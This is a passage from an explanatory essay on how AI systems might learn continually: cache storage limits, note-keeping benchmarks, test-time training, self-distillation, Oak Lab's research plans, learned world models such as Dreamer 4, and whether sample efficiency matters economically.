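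80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 328,000 bytes, or about 2.6 million bits per token

The ratio is about 35 million. Patel wondered whether it might explain why models seem so much more intelligent within a session than their training would suggest. Karpathy partly agreed. He compared what a model retains in its weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and the cache to working memory.

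The ratio overstates the difference in learning, however, because it compares storage space. The model computes the cache from the text with fixed weights, so the cache cannot contain more information about a session than the text does. At the earlier figures of 4 to 16 bits per token of text, the cache retains at most 50 to 200 times as much per token as the weights do. The training figure is also an average over vast amounts of repetitive text, much of which a model need not store.

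The storage figure explains why nobody can solve the problem just by never clearing the cache. Patel considered fitting an employee's first six months into a model's input. At his rate of 2,000 words an hour, 1,000 working hours come to about 2 million tokens. Storing those for one user in Llama's format would take 655 gigabytes, nearly five times the size of the model's weights. Video would take far more space, since Patel puts an hour of it at about a million tokens. Newer designs store less per token, and the model can summarise old material, but a summary may drop the detail that matters.

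### Learning by keeping notes

Most systems that improve with use do so by storing text. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures how much this helps. It gives a system a series of related tasks, such as 19 bugs in one program or 120 hands of poker against an opponent with a fixed weakness, then runs the same system again with its memory wiped between tasks. The gain is the difference between the two scores, scaled so that 1 roughly means reaching a reference ceiling.

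| What the system keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, in its input | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| Notes it writes to itself | 0.182 | 0.156 |
| Mem0, a separate memory program | – | 0.224 |
| ACE, a system that rewrites its own instructions | – | 0.077 |

All twelve systems improved with experience, but even the best got only about a quarter of the way to the ceiling. Keeping notes worked worse than keeping everything. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones are better at managing their notes. OpenAI's coding tool now lets GPT-6 Astra write notes as its input fills up and search everything it has dropped.

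Patel doubts that notes can ever be enough. In an essay, he imagined teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away after the first mistake and giving the next student written advice. No student would learn to play that way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that a model can get far more advice than a student can, and can write its own tools. He was confident that, with enough attempts, he could write a program that would make a robot play the saxophone.

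The evidence favours notes for some kinds of knowledge. The agents that solved the ARC games recorded rules in files and programs, and the rules of a game fit on a page. But a saxophonist's control of breath and lips is hard to write down, and much of what an experienced employee knows may be too.

### Moving a session into the weights

Test-time training, one of several ways to store what a model learns during a session, updates the model's weights on the material it is working on. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tried this on ARC puzzles in late 2024. They rotated and flipped the grids in each puzzle's few examples to make many more, trained the model briefly on those, let it answer and then discarded the changes. Accuracy was up to six times that of a model trained on similar puzzles but not adapted to each one. The extra examples helped because the researchers knew that flipping a grid usually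 leaves the puzzle's rule intact.

Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues applied the method to long texts in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (December 2025). Their model has a short memory for recent tokens and keeps training itself to predict the next token as it reads, so older material is stored only in its weights. An outer loop like the one Finn and colleagues used prepared the starting weights for this. With 3 billion weights, the model made as good use of longer texts as one that kept everything in its cache, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast. The method saves memory within a session, but the model starts from the same weights for each new text, so it does not learn from one session to the next.

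On-policy self-distillation, which Patel explains in an essay on learning on the job, aims at permanent learning. Suppose a model has worked with an engineer for a week and has the whole week in its input. A copy without that input attempts a task. At each token, a program compares the probabilities the two models give and adjusts the copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the experienced model's. If the experienced model gives a 90 per cent probability to backing up the database next and the copy gives it 10 per cent, the correction is large. The weights barely change where the two models agree.

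Learning from the teacher's corrections has two advantages over ordinary reinforcement learning. It doesn't require a way to check the final result, and it gives the copy feedback on each token instead of one judgment on the whole attempt. It also suits continual learning better than training on a transcript of the week's conversations, because an employee improves by remembering a few lessons, not by memorising every conversation. But once the copy makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake, and the teacher's corrections become less useful.

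In his slides *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (2026), Jonas Hübotter calls self-distillation a new paradigm for continual learning "from arbitrary data". The best evidence for this claim comes from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026). In that paper, Idan Shenfeld, Hübotter and colleagues used a model with demonstrations in its input to teach the same model without them. The taught model learned new skills and facts better than a model trained directly on the demonstrations, and it forgot much less of what it already knew. It could also learn several skills one after another.

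Self-distillation cannot teach a copy more than the experienced model extracted from its experience. If that model misses details in a manual, the copy will miss them too. The method also turns one session into many practice attempts and many small updates, so it needs less real experience but more computation, much as replay may do in the brain.

### Oak Lab's plan

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". One of the two remedies Oak Lab has in mind is to give every weight its own step size and let the system learn those sizes. Most weights would then barely move when a new example arrived.

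The earlier example of cats and fur hats shows why this could work. With equal step sizes, the first hat undid half of what the network had learned about cats. Now suppose the fur weight has a step size of zero and the whisker weight a step size of one. The first cat raises the whisker weight to 1 and scores 1. The hat has no whiskers, so it scores 0 and changes nothing. The network has learned from one example and forgotten nothing. But it could do so only because its step sizes acted as a prior that whiskers matter and fur does not, and it would have to learn that prior from earlier examples.

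The other remedy is continual backprop, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Ordinary training starts with random weights, whose variety is gradually lost. Continual backprop keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. In the experiments, networks were trained on a long series of image tasks. Ordinary networks became steadily worse at learning new tasks, while those trained with continual backprop kept learning. This is important for a system that must learn for years, but it is a different problem from forgetting. The experiments mainly measured how well the networks learned each new task, not how well they remembered old ones.

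Javed does not think engineers could apply these methods to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from the start, because the system needs to learn how to learn while it acquires knowledge. He said that researchers explored similar ideas between 2016 and 2018, but for a fixed family of problems, as in the work of Finn and colleagues. Oak Lab wants a system that learns how to learn from a single stream of experience. This is still a research plan, and Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.

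### Practising in a learned simulator

A machine can also learn from less real experience by practising in its own model of the world. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap built Dreamer 4 to do this and described it in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Its task was to find diamonds in the game Minecraft, which requires first gathering materials and making a series of tools, and takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in all.

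Dreamer 4 learns in three stages. Using recordings of people playing a game, it first trains a network to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions. Next, it learns to imitate those players and to predict when an action will earn a reward. Finally, it practises by reinforcement learning inside the video model, without playing the real game.

Dreamer 4 was the first system to get diamonds in Minecraft by learning from recordings alone. It succeeded in only 0.7 per cent of hour-long attempts, although it made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29 per cent. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recordings, roughly a hundredth of the video that OpenAI's earlier Minecraft agent had started from. For a person, 2,500 hours is more than five months of waking time. The experiment shows that computation can replace trial and error in the real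 game, but it is not evidence of learning from a few events.

Whether to count the imagined practice depends on what one wants to know. Byrnes gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that played 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it works. The number of real attempts would matter more to an engineer whose robot breaks when it falls.

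Patel would like language models to do something similar. A model could use a lot of computing power to build a simulation of a user's work and train in it overnight. He calls this dreaming and thinks it is much more speculative than self-distillation, because the world is harder to simulate than a board game. Javed and Sutton share this worry but conclude only that agents should practise in simulators that they build from their own experience and can correct, because people can't foresee everything a simulator needs. EfficientZero V2 learns a model and plans with it in Atari games, so Sutton was wrong, taken literally, when he told his interviewers that no system in the field does this. Javed said more carefully that no system does so with concepts it has discovered for itself.

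### Whether engineers need sample efficiency

Engineers may not need machines that learn like animals, since a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel notes that a person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. A model can be, because of the number of uses:

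cost per use = cost of learning the skill ÷ number of uses + cost of running the model

If teaching a model to prepare tax returns costs $100 million and it prepares a billion of them, the training costs 10 cents per return. If the same method, at the same total cost, teaches a skill specific to one company's accounts, and the company uses it 10,000 times, the training costs $10,000 per use.

People are also expensive to train. Mowshowitz points out that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency, and that many employees cost more than they produce at first. Comparisons of how many examples each learner needs leave out these costs.

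The present approach can go far in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where its predecessor scored 83 per cent. Astra has also helped to show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so it did this without learning as an animal does.

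Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for machine learning. A program can check a proof, and a model can try any number of times. The effect of each step is also known in advance, which is Sutton's reason for setting mathematics apart. Patel's essay on learning on the job calls such fields "grindable", because thousands of copies can attempt the same task from the same starting point. He used this idea to explain why models had been slow to learn to operate ordinary software. A thousand agents can't practise buying the same item on Amazon, for example, because the company would block them. But developers can build imitation websites for practice, and progress has continued. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on one test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75.

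Patel doubts that this will work for winning court cases or elections or for building a company. Each attempt takes months or years, nobody can rerun it with one decision changed, and the circumstances never recur exactly. The same difficulty affects ordinary jobs. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that a worker makes a hundred small judgements a day using skills and context learned on the job, and that developers cannot build all of those skills and context into a model beforehand. In a June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel said he still paid a person to edit transcripts, although a model could do it, because the model would not learn his preferences.

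Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the difference is one of degree. In his view, people learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but they are improving at both. He also thought models' weakness at learning on the job was not the main limit for most useful tasks at the time, and that a little extra training would solve Patel's problem with transcripts.

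No one yet knows whether enough practice on checkable tasks would produce a model that can learn any job within a session. Patel thinks it may not. He cites a remark by Amodei that models trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones, and asks why practice on office tasks would then prepare a model to found a business. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against his view because the games were new to the models, though each game takes only minutes and gives prompt feedback.

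Forethought suggests that AI companies could avoid collecting millions of examples for each job if their models first became good enough at AI research to invent a learning method as efficient as a person's. AI research takes place on computers, where a model can run experiments and see the results. Forethought argues that a method discovered this way should work for other jobs, because learning methods carry over much better than trained networks do. The same method produced programs that mastered chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound.

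These examples show that one method can learn many subjects, but it needed a great deal of data for each new one. It is less certain that a method that learns efficiently in one subject will also do so in others. Chan and colleagues found that the same transformer could learn new characters from a few examples after one kind of training but not after another. Forethought itself expects a delay, because models that learn slowly will have learned less about techniques they have just invented than about those described in millions of human documents.
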